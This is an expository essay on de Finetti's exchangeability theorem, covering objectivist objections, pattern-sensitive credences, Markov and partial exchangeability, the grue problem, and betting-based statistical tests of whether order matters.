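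But Gillies's condition is too strict as stated. When drawing without replacement or from Pólya's urn, each draw physically affects later ones, yet a forecaster can safely ignore their order. For Pólya's urn, Mr B's predictions would be exactly right. Independence is not sufficient either, since independent tosses of two coins with known, different biases are not exchangeable.

An objectivist can repair the condition by requiring only that every order of the same outcomes have the same real chance. This covers the urns and still excludes the game. The charge of circularity also remains, because the test for using exchangeability would again involve chances. Whether the charge succeeds depends on whether a subjectivist can describe Mr B's mistake without referring to chances.

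### Hintikka on unknown probabilities

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had examined the notion of independent trials with an unknown probability thirty years earlier, in *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem* (1970). He complained that philosophers had few satisfactory discussions of de Finetti's theorem. He thought the best, "and almost the only one", was R. B. Braithwaite's 1957 paper "On Unknown Probabilities".

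De Finetti dismissed the usual definition of "independent events with fixed but unknown probability" as nebulous. Hintikka objects that independence, at least, is clear enough for a subjectivist. De Finetti wrote elsewhere that "independent" means "devoid of influence on my opinion". By that definition, tosses of a coin of unknown bias are not independent. Objectivists who call them independent mean that they would be independent for someone who knew the bias, so the two sides disagree about whether such a bias exists.

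Hintikka notices that de Finetti treats urns and coins differently, apparently because the proportion of balls of each colour in an urn is "an objective fact which can be directly verified". The running total in Gillies's game is the same sort of fact, since anyone who watched the tosses could check it. A subjectivist can say, without saying anything about chance, that Mr B failed to consider it.

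Hintikka also warns against assuming plain independence. He criticises the statistician Herbert Robbins for restricting the Bayesian treatment of a problem to independent variables, which he regards as a refusal to learn from experience. But he adds that it is still unclear exactly which sets of beliefs count as learning from experience. This matters because Ms A and Mr B both learn from the colours, but she uses the length of the current run while he uses the totals.

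### The suspicious subjectivist

A subjectivist can reply that Mr B did not have to assume exchangeability. Dawid, in *Probability, Causality And The Empirical World*, stresses that de Finetti tried to understand when and why it might be reasonable to model coin tosses as independent with a constant probability, instead of taking this for granted as people usually do. At the Second Berkeley Symposium, de Finetti described the subjective theory as one that ignores the restrictions other theories impose. Someone who suspects that colours might come in runs does not have exchangeable beliefs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

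Even a small suspicion that the colours follow the game's rule can make a difference. Suppose Mr B gives 1% of his credence to the rule and the rest to exchangeable colours with a uniform μ. The record of 35 goes has probability 1/21,420 under the exchangeable hypothesis and about 1/1,940 under the rule, which is 11 times as much, so his credence in the rule rises from 1% to 10%. The next fourteen digits of π all give blue, which lowers it to about 3%, because under the rule a new run is likely to be short. But if the colours do come from the game, his credence in the rule will approach certainty in the long run, because the proportion of blue converges under the exchangeable hypothesis and almost surely doesn't in the game.

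The meaning of this 1% is disputed. Gillies denies that bets can measure someone's belief in a universal law, and the philosopher Ian Hacking denied that betting on such laws makes sense. Berkovitz explains that de Finetti assigned probabilities only to events that people can verify, and nobody can verify that a rule will always hold. Hintikka replies to Hacking that de Finetti's results show precisely what it means for a subjectivist to bet on generalisations. In this case, giving the rule some credence means, among other things, considering blue, red, blue, red more probable than blue, red, red, blue. Four goes are enough to settle bets on both sequences.

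A better objection is that Mr B had to think of the rule in advance. Nobody can list every way trials might depend on one another, and conditioning on results never adds a hypothesis to the list. Giving some credence to weaker symmetries, such as that of a Markov chain, covers many more cases, but not all.

Berkovitz finds an answer in de Finetti's later lectures, which distinguish two ways of responding to results. A person who conditions on new information keeps the same opinion and updates it. A person can also revise the opinion itself, after noticing that the earlier judgement was careless or incomplete. De Finetti thought real people do both. "There is nothing of which one cannot repent!", he said. He also warned against settling on probabilities by mechanically applying a standard procedure. The warning applies to Mr B if he keeps using Laplace's rule through several hundred reds in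 a row.

For de Finetti, the symmetry in exchangeability is in the mind, not in the objects, but Berkovitz points out that beliefs about symmetries in objects often prompt it. In a passage quoted in Entropic Thoughts' *The Hypothesis of the Fair Coin*, de Finetti observes that there is less reason to suspect bias if someone changes the coin between tosses. He clearly expected people to consider physical facts when judging whether one result bears on another.

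This answers the charge that a subjectivist must stay with Mr B's predictions, but it leaves the theory rather vague about when to abandon them. De Finetti called empirical tests of probability "a contradiction in terms", because every possible result is compatible with the theory. He allowed that people may replace a probabilistic theory that does badly with a more promising one. An objectivist can fairly ask how badly it must do. But objectivists face much the same question, because a long run of blue is also possible if the goes are independent. They too must decide which patterns to look for and how much evidence to require before giving up independence.

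### Mr B's mistake without objective chances

Suppose Mr B were an objectivist, certain that the colours are independent and have a constant chance, and that he considered all values of that chance equally probable. By de Finetti's theorem, he would make the same predictions as before at every go. He would lose the same bets to Ms A, and conditioning on the results would never make him doubt independence. So the bad predictions come from ruling out dependence, which someone can do under either interpretation of probability.

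Gillies could answer that his objectivist would treat independence as a conjecture and test it. That is an advantage over anyone who adopts exchangeability and never reconsiders it, but a subjectivist who keeps some credence for dependence, or is ready to revise, can be just as cautious.

We also don't need objective chances to explain why Ms A does better. Gillies reports that de Finetti used to ask his students for betting odds on Italian football matches, and invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best, because he knew the most about football. Similarly, Ms A does better because she knows more than Mr B about the game. In the example above there were no chances for her to know, because every decimal of π is a fixed mathematical fact. Her rule still gave the 35 colours 11 times the probability that Mr B's did.

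The remaining probability in the game is the 1/2 that Ms A gives to heads on each toss. For a real coin, Gillies would call this an objective chance. De Finetti would call it the credence of someone whose μ has all its weight at 1/2. Any given sequence of colours has the same probability on both accounts, so no record of the game could favour one account over the other.

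## The view that reasonable beliefs are not fully exchangeable

Suppose the first twenty tosses of a coin land HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT. Most people would expect heads next. They would have no idea what to expect after THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT. Both records contain ten heads and ten tails, so someone with exchangeable credences must give heads the same probability after either record.

Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, uses these two records to argue that reasonable credences are not exchangeable. Gillies objected that trials may really depend on one another. Schwarz considers only what a sensible person should expect after seeing a pattern, without mentioning real chances, so a subjectivist has to answer this argument too.

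### Twenty alternating tosses

If μ is uniform, every count of heads from 0 to 20 in twenty tosses is equally probable, so ten heads has probability 1/21. Ten heads can occur in 184,756 different sequences, so each of these has probability 1/(21 × 184,756), or about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷.

Suppose someone gives a credence of one in ten thousand to the hypothesis that the tosses will alternate for ever, starting with heads, and the rest to a coin with a uniform μ. The alternating record has a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis, 3.9 million times its probability under the second. The odds therefore shift from about 10,000 to 1 against the alternating hypothesis to about 388 to 1 in its favour, and the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.999.

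The starting probability of strict alternation matters surprisingly little. If it is one in ten thousand, alternation becomes the more probable hypothesis at the twelfth toss. If it is one in a trillion, this happens at the thirty-eighth. The patternless record, by contrast, rules out strict alternation at its first toss, and the same person gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5 on the twenty-first.

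Exchangeable credences can't give the alternating sequence of twenty tosses a probability as high as one in ten thousand. It must have the same probability as each of the 184,755 other arrangements of ten heads and ten tails, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so none can exceed 1/184,756. For a hundred tosses the maximum is about one in 10²⁹, and for an endless series it is zero.

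Evidence cannot raise a credence that starts at zero. Zabell explains that the remedy for the sunrise was to give some weight to θ = 1. That remedy doesn't work for a coin that alternates between heads and tails, because no value of θ makes a coin alternate.

The predictions never improve either. Whatever μ someone starts with, and however long the pattern has lasted, the probability that the next two tosses land heads and then tails is an average of θ(1−θ), which is never more than 1/4. With a uniform μ, the predictions are slightly worse than guessing. After 21 alternating tosses, heads lead by one, so Laplace's rule gives another head a probability of 12/23, although the next toss in the pattern is tails.

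Neth's *Gruesome predictions* (2026) describes the same problem for emeralds that turn out green, blue, green, blue and so on, and cites earlier discussions by Nelson Goodman (1946) and I. J. Good (1969).

The argument works best against people who make exchangeability compulsory. According to Huttegger (2016), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap treated such symmetries as requirements of rationality in his early work on inductive logic. De Finetti did not require exchangeability, and a subjectivist can again reply that the theorem doesn't apply to someone who suspects a pattern. But if sensible people nearly always suspect patterns, the theorem applies to almost nobody, and it can't explain what people mean when they talk about chance.

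### Two coins that look almost alike

The usual reply is to assume less symmetry. De Finetti himself took the first step in 1938 by dividing trials into types and requiring exchangeability only within each type. He gives an example of two coins, which Fortini and Petrone translate. If the coins look exactly alike, one may treat all the tosses as exchangeable. If they are completely different, the tosses of one coin may tell us nothing about the other. If they look almost alike, the results of one still affect the probabilities for the other, but in a "less direct" way.

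Beliefs about the two coins are partially exchangeable if reordering the results of either coin among themselves never changes the joint probabilities. Exchanging a result of coin A for a result of coin B may change them. If both series could continue without end, a version of de Finetti's theorem holds with two unknown probabilities. For h heads and t tails with coin A, and h′ heads and t′ tails with coin B,

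P(the given results) = ∫∫ θ_A^h (1−θ_A)^t θ_B^h′ (1−θ_B)^t′ dμ(θ_A, θ_B)

The mixing distribution μ now covers pairs of values, and it determines how much we can learn about one coin by tossing the other. Suppose each coin has a bias of either 0.3 or 0.7. Both are 0.7 with probability 0.4, both are 0.3 with probability 0.4, and the two mixed cases have probability 0.1 each. Before any tosses, the probability of heads is 0.5 for each coin. A head with coin A raises this to 0.58 for coin A and 0.548 for coin B. If the coins had to have the same bias, both figures would be 0.58, and if their biases were independent, coin B would stay at 0.5. Tosses of coin A alone can't raise the probability of heads with coin B above 0.62, however many there are. But after many tosses of coin B itself, results from coin A barely change that probability.

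Outcomes from a single object can also be of different types. De Finetti mentions tosses of one coin by two people, or at different temperatures and air pressures. Fortini and Petrone describe a cancer treatment tested in several hospitals, where each patient's tumour either shrinks or doesn't. If every hospital gives the same dose, it may be reasonable to treat the hospitals as exchangeable, as well as the patients within each. If the doses differ, the hospitals' labels matter, and μ should make similar success rates more probable for hospitals with similar doses.

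Partial exchangeability can even deal with the alternating coin. Someone could treat the odd-numbered tosses as one type and the even-numbered tosses as another, with a separate uniform distribution for each. After the twenty alternating tosses, all ten odd-numbered ones have landed heads, so the twenty-first lands heads with probability 11/12. But this works only if the person thinks of dividing the tosses this way, and a different pattern may need a different division, as HHTHHT would need three types.

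### When the last result matters

De Finetti suggested a less contrived way to divide a single sequence, using the previous result as the type (Di Cecco, 2009, *On the extendibility of partially and Markov exchangeable binary sequences*). Tosses that follow a head would form one group, and those that follow a tail another. This would suit the rainy days that de Finetti had excluded from his "random phenomena", because whether it rained yesterday is relevant to whether it rains today.

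*De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) uses a slightly different condition, Markov exchangeability, under which the probability of a sequence depends only on its first result and its transition counts. For example, HHTHT and HTHHT must have the same probability because both start with heads and have one transition from heads to heads, two from heads to tails and one from tails to heads. HHHTT also has three heads and two tails, but its transitions are different, so it may have a different probability.

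Their theorem applies to recurrent sequences, those that return to their first result infinitely often with probability one. A recurrent sequence is Markov exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of Markov chains. For coin tosses, let s and u again be the probabilities of heads after a head and after a tail. Any sequence that starts with heads then has probability

P(H first) × ∫∫ s^a (1−s)^b u^c (1−u)^d dμ(s, u)

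where a and b count the heads and tails that follow a head, and c and d count those that follow a tail. As in de Finetti's theorem, the long-run frequencies converge. Here they are the frequencies of heads after a head and of heads after a tail, and μ describes the believer's uncertainty about them.

Someone with beliefs of this kind quickly learns to expect alternation. Suppose the first toss is fair and μ is uniform over all pairs of s and u. In the twenty alternating tosses, nine tails are followed by another toss, which is always heads. Laplace's rule, applied only to tosses that follow tails, gives heads a probability of 10/11 on the next toss. The whole record has probability 1/220 under these beliefs, about 17,600 times its probability under a uniform μ over θ.

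The recurrence condition excludes sequences that change once and never change back. Suppose someone is certain that a coin will land heads exactly a hundred times and then tails forever. Their beliefs are trivially Markov exchangeable, because no other sequence has the same first result and the same transitions. But they aren't a mixture of Markov chains. In any chain, a first run of exactly 100 heads is no more probable than a first run of exactly 99, since it needs one more repeat, and the same is true of any average over chains. Di Cecco points out that with two possible results, such one-way sequences are the only exceptions. With more possible results there are others, and *Predictive Characterization of Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2014) notes that proving a process is recurrent is generally difficult.

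A different assumption, stationarity, also leads to mixtures of chains. Beliefs are stationary if the probability of any given string of consecutive results does not depend on where in the sequence it begins. Zaman (1986), in *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability*, shows that if a finite sequence is both stationary and Markov exchangeable, any short enough run of consecutive results within it is nearly a mixture of chains.

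Stationarity alone is an even weaker condition. The notebook *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012) presents de Finetti's theorem as a special case of a result about all stationary processes. Every stationary process is a mixture of "ergodic" processes, in which each finite pattern has the same long-run frequency on every run. I.i.d. sequences are the simplest ergodic processes. A sequence that alternates forever between heads and tails is also ergodic, if it is equally likely to start with either.

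### Patterns, chains and coins together

Schwarz doesn't think that weaker symmetries solve the problem. Someone who knows nothing about where a sequence comes from should take seriously that it may come from a stable chance process, a Markov chain or a deterministic rule. Reasonable credences are then a mixture of all three. According to Schwarz, such a mixture is not exchangeable, nor is it partially exchangeable, Markov exchangeable or stationary.

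His own example doesn't rule out Markov exchangeability. Strict alternation is a Markov chain with s = 0 and u = 1, and i.i.d. tosses are a chain with s = u. A mixture of i.i.d. tosses, other Markov chains and strict alternation is therefore still Markov exchangeable.

More complicated patterns break the symmetry. HHTHHT and HHHTHT start with the same result and have the same transitions, but anyone who suspects that HHT will keep repeating must consider the first more probable. A person with Markov exchangeable beliefs can't learn this pattern. After twenty tosses of it, the uniform μ over s and u gives tails a probability of only 7/15 on the next toss, even though that toss must be tails if the pattern continues. Letting the probabilities depend on the last two results would solve this case but would fail for some longer patterns. If heads came up on exactly the prime-numbered tosses, no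 fixed number of earlier results would be enough to predict the next one, because the gaps between primes get arbitrarily long.

So Schwarz's conclusion holds for people who take a wide range of patterns seriously. He suggests that a follower of de Finetti could look for symmetry in only part of their credences. Suppose someone is unsure whether a sequence is on a finite list D of deterministic patterns, such as HTHT… and HHTHHT…, or comes from a coin of unknown bias. Their credences as a whole have no useful symmetry, but their credences given that the sequence is not on the list are a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, so de Finetti's theorem applies to those.

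Schwarz worries that these remaining credences are not strictly exchangeable, because they rule out the listed patterns but not their reorderings. This worry seems unnecessary. A coin with a bias strictly between 0 and 1 already gives every endless sequence probability zero, so ruling out a few of them doesn't change any probabilities. The first twenty tosses are still exactly as likely to land HTHT…HT, but the pattern must break down later.

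He also suspects that the list need not be finite. This is right under the usual axiom of countable additivity, because an infinite list of patterns still has total probability zero for such a coin. One such list can contain every pattern that a finite rule can describe. De Finetti preferred not to assume the axiom, so he would have to limit the list to finitely many patterns.

If μ spreads smoothly over all Markov chains, and so over all pairs of s and u, the pairs with s = u have probability zero. A person with this μ is then certain that the tosses are not i.i.d. To avoid this, Schwarz gives the coin hypothesis its own weight, separate from the weight on the chains.

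This is a good answer to the alternating coin. The person with one ten-thousandth of their credence on alternation is an example, since everything else they believe is exchangeable. If the twenty-first toss lands tails, that rules out alternation, and they give heads a probability of 11/23 on the next toss, as Laplace's rule would. But the theorem no longer gives a reason to rely on counts alone. It describes how people should reason once they have set the patterns aside, but it doesn't determine which patterns to include or how much credence they deserve.

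### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a "universal prior" that gives every computable pattern some weight, with more weight for simpler patterns. The prior probability of a sequence is the probability that a general-purpose computer's output begins with that sequence when its program is a string of random bits. A particular program of n bits occurs with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so sequences that short programs can print are much more probable than those that need long ones.

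If a 30-bit program prints HT forever, for example, endless alternation has a prior probability of at least 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. By the 28th toss, the alternating record has a smaller probability than that under a coin with a uniform μ. A patternless record has no such short program, and the computer can do little better than list its results.

Schwarz calls this prior attractive and notes that it has very few symmetries. Two sequences of the same length almost never have the same probability. If this prior is the standard for ideal reasoning, ideal credences are about as far from exchangeable as possible.

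But the prior is not computable. There is no general method for determining which programs will eventually print a given sequence, so nobody can use the prior exactly. It also depends on the choice of computer, because a program that is short for one machine may be long for another. This choice matters less as results accumulate, since a fixed amount of extra code can translate between any two machines, but it can matter a lot for the first few dozen tosses.

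### What a limited memory can hold

Schwarz's other defence of de Finetti, described earlier, starts from these practical limits. Schwarz argues that brains store the two numbers of a beta distribution because they have no room for a separate credence in every sequence. At eight bytes per credence, a list covering all 2⁵⁰ sequences of fifty tosses would fill about nine million gigabytes, and every toss would require updating all of it.

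The argument is convincing for symmetry in general but less so for exchangeability, because limited memory rules out an unlimited list of patterns but still leaves room for a short one. Four numbers are enough to store beta distributions for both s and u, so a person with Markov exchangeable beliefs needs only two more numbers than a person with exchangeable ones. Adding the alternating pattern to the coin takes one more number, the pattern's current weight. Someone who stores three numbers can therefore expect heads after HTHT…HT and still treat nearly all other sequences with the same count alike.

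Credences that take little memory to store may also suit the world badly. *Learning and projectibility* argues that animals in the wild rarely meet "the pretty symmetries dear to the hearts of statisticians", such as exchangeability. An animal raised in a cage or a maze, where objects stay in fixed positions, can have great difficulty adapting when released. It has to learn in a way that still works when conditions change, and treating all past cases alike may not help.

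### Green and grue

Exchangeability also depends on how we describe the results. Jeffrey's girls and "goys" were a version of Goodman's problem about emeralds. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has yet. All the emeralds observed so far have been both green and grue, but the next one can't be both.

Neth works through the smallest case, with two emeralds that are each green (G) or blue (B). An emerald counts as grue if it is green and comes first or blue and comes second. One person considers zero, one and two green emeralds equally probable. Another considers zero, one and two grue emeralds equally probable.

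| Equal probability for each number of | GG | GB | BG | BB | Second is green, given that the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green emeralds | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Grue emeralds | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The second person learns backwards by ordinary standards, since seeing a green emerald makes them expect a blue one. With only two emeralds, both people have exchangeable beliefs about colour, because each considers GB and BG equally probable. With three, the second person's beliefs are still exchangeable for "grue" but no longer for "green". If later emeralds count as grue when they are blue, this person gives GBB a probability of 1/4 but BBG only 1/12.

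On the subjectivist view, which Neth attributes to Skyrms, nothing objective favours either word.

Neth tries to do better in *Random Emeralds*. Suppose we are about to draw two emeralds at random, and an angel tells us that one is green and the other blue. We have no reason to think that the green one will come first. Neth generalises this into a principle. If we consider every order of drawing the emeralds equally likely, and learning which emeralds are green would give us no information about when we will draw them, then our credences must be exchangeable for "green".

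Under exchangeability, "all emeralds are grue" must start with a low probability. Suppose it means that the first five of ten emeralds are green and the rest are blue. That is one of 252 equally probable arrangements of five green and five blue emeralds, so its probability can't exceed 1/252. If the first five of fifty are green and the rest are blue, the limit is about one in two million. "All emeralds are green" has no such limit, because there is only one way to arrange fifty green emeralds.

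Someone who prefers "grue" could try to reverse the argument by claiming that learning which emeralds are grue would tell us nothing about when we will draw them. Neth replies that under random sampling this is true of green but not of grue. Both conditions concern credences, so a person could coherently reverse them, but they would have to believe that a stone's colour is connected with its place in the order of drawing. That belief would be strange for stones picked at random from a bag. It is less strange in another of Neth's examples, where green emeralds are lighter and tend to lie closer to the surface, so miners find them first. The choice between "green" and "grue" therefore depends partly on what we believe about emeralds and how we find them, not only on which words we are used to.

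I. J. Good thought that nobody would accept exchangeability without physical probability and independence already "at the back of your mind". Neth's principle suggests Good's claim is too strong, since both of the principle's conditions are about credences rather than physical chance.

However, the counting argument that limits the probability of a grue-like sequence also limits that of an alternating one. GGGGGBBBBB and GBGBGBGBGB both contain five green emeralds out of ten, so under exchangeability neither can have a probability above 1/252. Exchangeability therefore can't justify dismissing the first pattern as absurd while still allowing us to learn the second. Markov exchangeability with recurrence does distinguish them in the long run, because it allows endless alternation but excludes a single switch from green to blue that never reverses.

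Doubt about random sampling offers another way to understand the alternating case. If someone draws emeralds at random, the probability that fifty of them alternate in colour, starting with green, is at most one in 126 trillion. Anyone who saw this happen would sooner doubt that the sampling was random than accept the coincidence. Exchangeability was reasonable only on the assumption that the sampling was random, so a person who was never quite certain of that did not have fully exchangeable beliefs from the start.

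## Whether data can show that order matters

If a coin alternates between heads and tails for twenty tosses, there is clear reason to doubt that order is irrelevant, even without a statistical test. Weaker dependence is harder to see, so a tester usually sets a limit in advance on the probability of rejecting exchangeability when the trials are exchangeable, for example at most 5%. A test has power against a kind of dependence if it is likely to reject exchangeability when the trials have that dependence.

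### Departures that leave no trace

No test on a single endless sequence can distinguish an exchangeable source from an i.i.d. one. The coin drawn from the bag has a bias of either 0.3 or 0.7, and its tosses look exactly like i.i.d. tosses with that bias. Detecting the dependence would take many series, each with a coin freshly drawn from the bag, because some would have about 30% heads and others about 70%.

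Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, shows that exchangeability and the assumption of independent tosses of a single coin have exactly the same tests. Suppose a test has a false alarm rate of at most 5% whatever the coin's bias. By de Finetti's theorem, every exchangeable source is a mixture of coins. The test's false alarm rate for that source is an average of its rates for those coins, so it is also at most 5%.

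This equivalence fails if the number of trials is fixed in advance. In 1,000 i.i.d. tosses, the probability of exactly 500 heads is at most 2.52%, whatever the bias. A tester who chose this event beforehand could reject the hypothesis that the tosses are i.i.d. if it happened, but the results could still be exchangeable, like draws that empty an urn of 500 red and 500 white balls. The difference between i.i.d. and exchangeable results can be larger when there are more kinds of result. Seven i.i.d. draws from the numbers 1 to 7 are all different with a probability of at most 0.6%, while draws that empty an urn of seven numbered balls are always all different.

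No test can reliably detect certain departures from exchangeability. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.1 on the first toss and 0.2 on every later one. Even a tester who knew both probabilities could use only the first toss as evidence. If it lands tails, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower first-toss probability is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and later tosses do not change it.

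Dependence that fades quickly can also go undetected. Suppose toss n repeats the previous result with probability 0.5 + 0.1/n. Someone who knew this rule and tested it against a fair coin would expect the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to reach only about 0.013, however long the series. Dependence that fades more slowly can be detected. Ramdas and colleagues analyse a tendency to repeat that shrinks roughly in proportion to ln n/√n. The long-run frequencies of heads and of repeats match those of a fair coin, but the evidence against exchangeability grows without limit.

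A tester must also decide which patterns to look for. If a record has a fixed length, exchangeability makes all arrangements with the same count equally probable, so a 5% test can reject exchangeability for at most 5% of the arrangements for each count. For ten heads in twenty tosses, that is 9,237 of the 184,756 arrangements. The tester can include the alternating sequence, but any other pattern the tester adds also counts toward that limit.

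### Why fair bets cannot grow

Many recent tests measure evidence by the capital of an imaginary bettor. The bettor starts with 1 and bets on each result before seeing it, at odds that would be fair if the tested hypothesis were true. The bettor can never go into debt. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C (Ville's inequality, 1939). A tester who rejects the hypothesis when the capital reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, even if they check after every result and stop whenever they like.

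This works well against a single known coin. A bettor who correctly expects alternation can double their capital at every toss of a supposedly fair coin. But Ramdas and colleagues prove that if the odds must be fair or unfavourable to the bettor under every exchangeable source, and the bettor sees all the data, the capital can never rise above 1.

They use a geometric argument, but there is a shorter one for coin tosses. Suppose the next bet multiplies the capital by *a* if the coin lands heads and by *b* if it lands tails. The bet must not favour the bettor for any coin, so

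θa + (1−θ)b ≤ 1 for every θ between 0 and 1

Taking θ close to 1 shows that *a* can't be more than 1, and taking θ close to 0 shows the same for *b*. So neither result can increase the capital. Earlier tosses don't change this, because no finite record rules out any value of θ strictly between 0 and 1.

### Playing against every coin at once

Ramdas and colleagues get round this by having the bettor play a separate game against each possible coin and counting only the lowest capital across the games as evidence. If the tosses are exchangeable, they come from some coin, and the lowest capital can't exceed the capital in the game against that coin. The lowest capital is therefore an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value, if the tested hypothesis is true, is at most 1 whenever the tester stops. Capital from fair bets is always an e-process, but as *Optimal distribution-free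 sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) notes, not every e-process is the capital from fair bets.

Suppose first that the bettor suspects strict alternation, starting with heads. The best bets against a coin of bias θ make the capital equal to the likelihood ratio, which is 1 divided by θ^h (1−θ)^t while the pattern lasts, where h and t are the numbers of heads and tails so far. The capital is lowest against the coin that best fits the record, whose bias is the observed proportion of heads. If the tosses alternate as suspected, this lowest capital is 16 after four tosses and about 29 after five, so the tester can reject exchangeability at the fifth toss.

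Usually the bettor has no such definite pattern in mind and suspects only that each result depends on the one before. The numerator is then an average over all Markov chains, that is, over all pairs of values for s and u, the probabilities of heads after a head and after a tail. Ramdas and colleagues give each of the two a weight proportional to 1/√(x(1−x)) at the value x. With these weights, the prediction for the next toss is simple. If heads has followed a head *a* times and tails has followed a head *b* times, the probability of heads after another head is (*a* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), and the rule after tails is the same. The first toss has probability ½. The e-process is then

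R = (average probability of the record over all chains) / [(h/n)^h (t/n)^t]

where n is the number of tosses so far.

For the twenty alternating tosses, the numerator is 0.0163 and the denominator is 2⁻²⁰, so R is about 17,100. R passes 20 at the tenth toss, so not knowing which chain to expect delays the bettor by only five tosses. If the tosses are really exchangeable, R tends to zero, typically in proportion to 1/n, because the bettor keeps betting money on chains that don't fit.

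The growth rate depends on how much the last result reduces uncertainty about the next. Let H(x) = −x ln x − (1−x) ln(1−x), a measure of uncertainty called entropy, and let p be the long-run proportion of heads. Here s and u stand for the long-run frequencies of heads after a head and after a tail. If these limits exist, then (ln R)/n converges to

r* = H(p) − p H(s) − (1−p) H(u)

The growth rate r* is positive unless s = u. For the chain that repeats with probability 0.6, r* is 0.693 − 0.673 = 0.020 per toss. Averaging over chains reduces R, and with that reduction included, R would typically take about 400 tosses to reach 20. For a person whose coin lands on the side it started on with probability 0.508, r* is only 0.000128, and R would take about 110,000 flips to reach 20. When dependence is weak, halving it cuts the growth rate to a quarter.

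Ramdas and colleagues tried the test on daily rainfall, one of the examples de Finetti had excluded from his "random phenomena". Their data covered 4,404 days in north London from January 2007 to January 2019, and it rained on 59% of them. The test firmly rejected exchangeability.

The test can also detect a change in a coin's bias, although it was not designed to. In a simulation, 5,000 independent tosses with a 0.1 probability of heads were followed by 5,000 with a probability of 0.4. Most heads came in the second half, where heads was more likely, so heads followed 34% of heads but only 22% of tails. R shrank during the first half and rose above 10²⁰ by the end. A rejection therefore shows that order matters, but not whether one toss influenced the next or the coin's bias changed.

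If the tosses continued at 0.4 forever, R would eventually fall back towards zero, because the first 5,000 would become a negligible part of the record. This doesn't affect a tester who rejects as soon as R reaches 20, but one who continues has to report the final capital, not its peak. Ramdas and colleagues describe an adjustment that protects past gains but reduces their size, turning a peak of 10²⁰ into a permanent capital of roughly 10¹⁷.

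### A predictable pattern that passes

Anyone who knows the last two results in the sequence HHTTHHTT…, or 00110011… in the notation of Ramdas and colleagues, can predict the next one with certainty. But half the results are heads, half of all heads are followed by another head, and half of all tails are followed by a head. So p, s and u are all ½, and r* is zero. After 100 tosses, R is about 0.013. A test that uses only the previous result therefore can't distinguish this sequence from tosses of a fair coin.

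A test that averages over chains with a two-step memory detects the pattern quickly. If it gives the first two tosses a probability of ½ each, its capital passes 20 at the thirteenth toss. To cover longer memories, Ramdas and colleagues add up the e-processes for every memory length k, with weights 6/(π²k²), which sum to 1. The total is also an e-process, and it eventually detects any recurrent chain with a finite memory that is not i.i.d. or constant. But the penalty for averaging roughly doubles with each extra step of memory, so detecting long-range dependence can take far more data.

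The numerator can come from any forecaster, human or machine, instead of chains, as long as the forecaster states a probability for each toss before seeing it. The numerator is then the product of the probabilities the forecaster gave to the observed outcomes, and the denominator is still the probability under the best-fitting coin. The limit on false alarms holds however bad the forecasts are, but the test will detect only patterns that the forecaster can use to predict the tosses.

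Comparing a rule with the best-fitting coin is a demanding test. In Gillies's game of red or blue, Ms A's rule gave the first 35 colours 11 times the probability that Mr B's predictions did. But the coin that best fits those colours also makes them much more probable than Mr B's predictions did, and Ms A's rule gave them only 1.1 times the probability that this coin does. By this standard, the first 35 goes are almost no evidence that order matters.

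### Betting with part of the data hidden

A tester can also play one game instead of many and hide some of the data from the bettor. Vladimir Vovk and others developed one such method from conformal prediction, a technique for making prediction intervals that relies on exchangeability. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues, 2012) explains how the test works. Each time a new item arrives, the tester scores every item so far for how unusual it is compared with the rest. The tester then converts the new item's rank among these scores, breaking ties at random, into a p-value between 0 and 1 that is small if the item is unusual.

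If the items are exchangeable, the tenth is equally likely to have any rank among the first ten, whatever the earlier ranks were. The p-values are therefore independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The bettor bets on the p-values, for example by predicting that too many will be small.

The bettor must not see the items themselves. If the items are measurements from a known distribution and the first nine are all very low, the tenth has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the highest, so a bet that treats all ranks as equally likely is no longer fair. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that fair capital must stay constant if the bettor sees the full data, but can grow if the bettor sees only the p-values.

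Fedorova and colleagues tested 9,298 images of handwritten digits from US postal codes, which come as a training set followed by a test set. In the original order, the capital reached 2.0 × 10¹⁰ with one betting method and 3.9 × 10⁸ with another. After random shuffling, which makes any finite data set exchangeable, both methods ended with about 0.01.

Ramdas and colleagues consider conformal tests particularly good at detecting change points. In *On the Detection of Concept Changes in Time-Varying Data Stream*, Ho and Wechsler (2005) simulated streams of 100,000 items whose source changed every thousand items. When they raised an alarm only once the capital reached 100, nearly all alarms were correct. A threshold of 4 detected changes sooner, but about 80% of alarms were correct.

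The p-values have the same distribution under every exchangeable source, so a tester can choose the threshold by simulating the capital with ordinary random numbers and seeing how high it tends to rise. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) sets thresholds this way. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) calculates a threshold for a test that will end after 200 observations. This threshold is lower than the usual 20, so the test rejects more often, while its false-alarm rate stays close to 5%. The rate rises above 5% if the tester continues past 200 observations.

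Saha and Ramdas (2023), in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, hide much less from the bettor, who learns each pair of results but not their order. If the two results are the same, there is nothing to bet on. If they are a head and a tail, HT and TH are equally probable under every exchangeable source, whatever the earlier results were, so the bettor can bet on the order as if on a fair coin.

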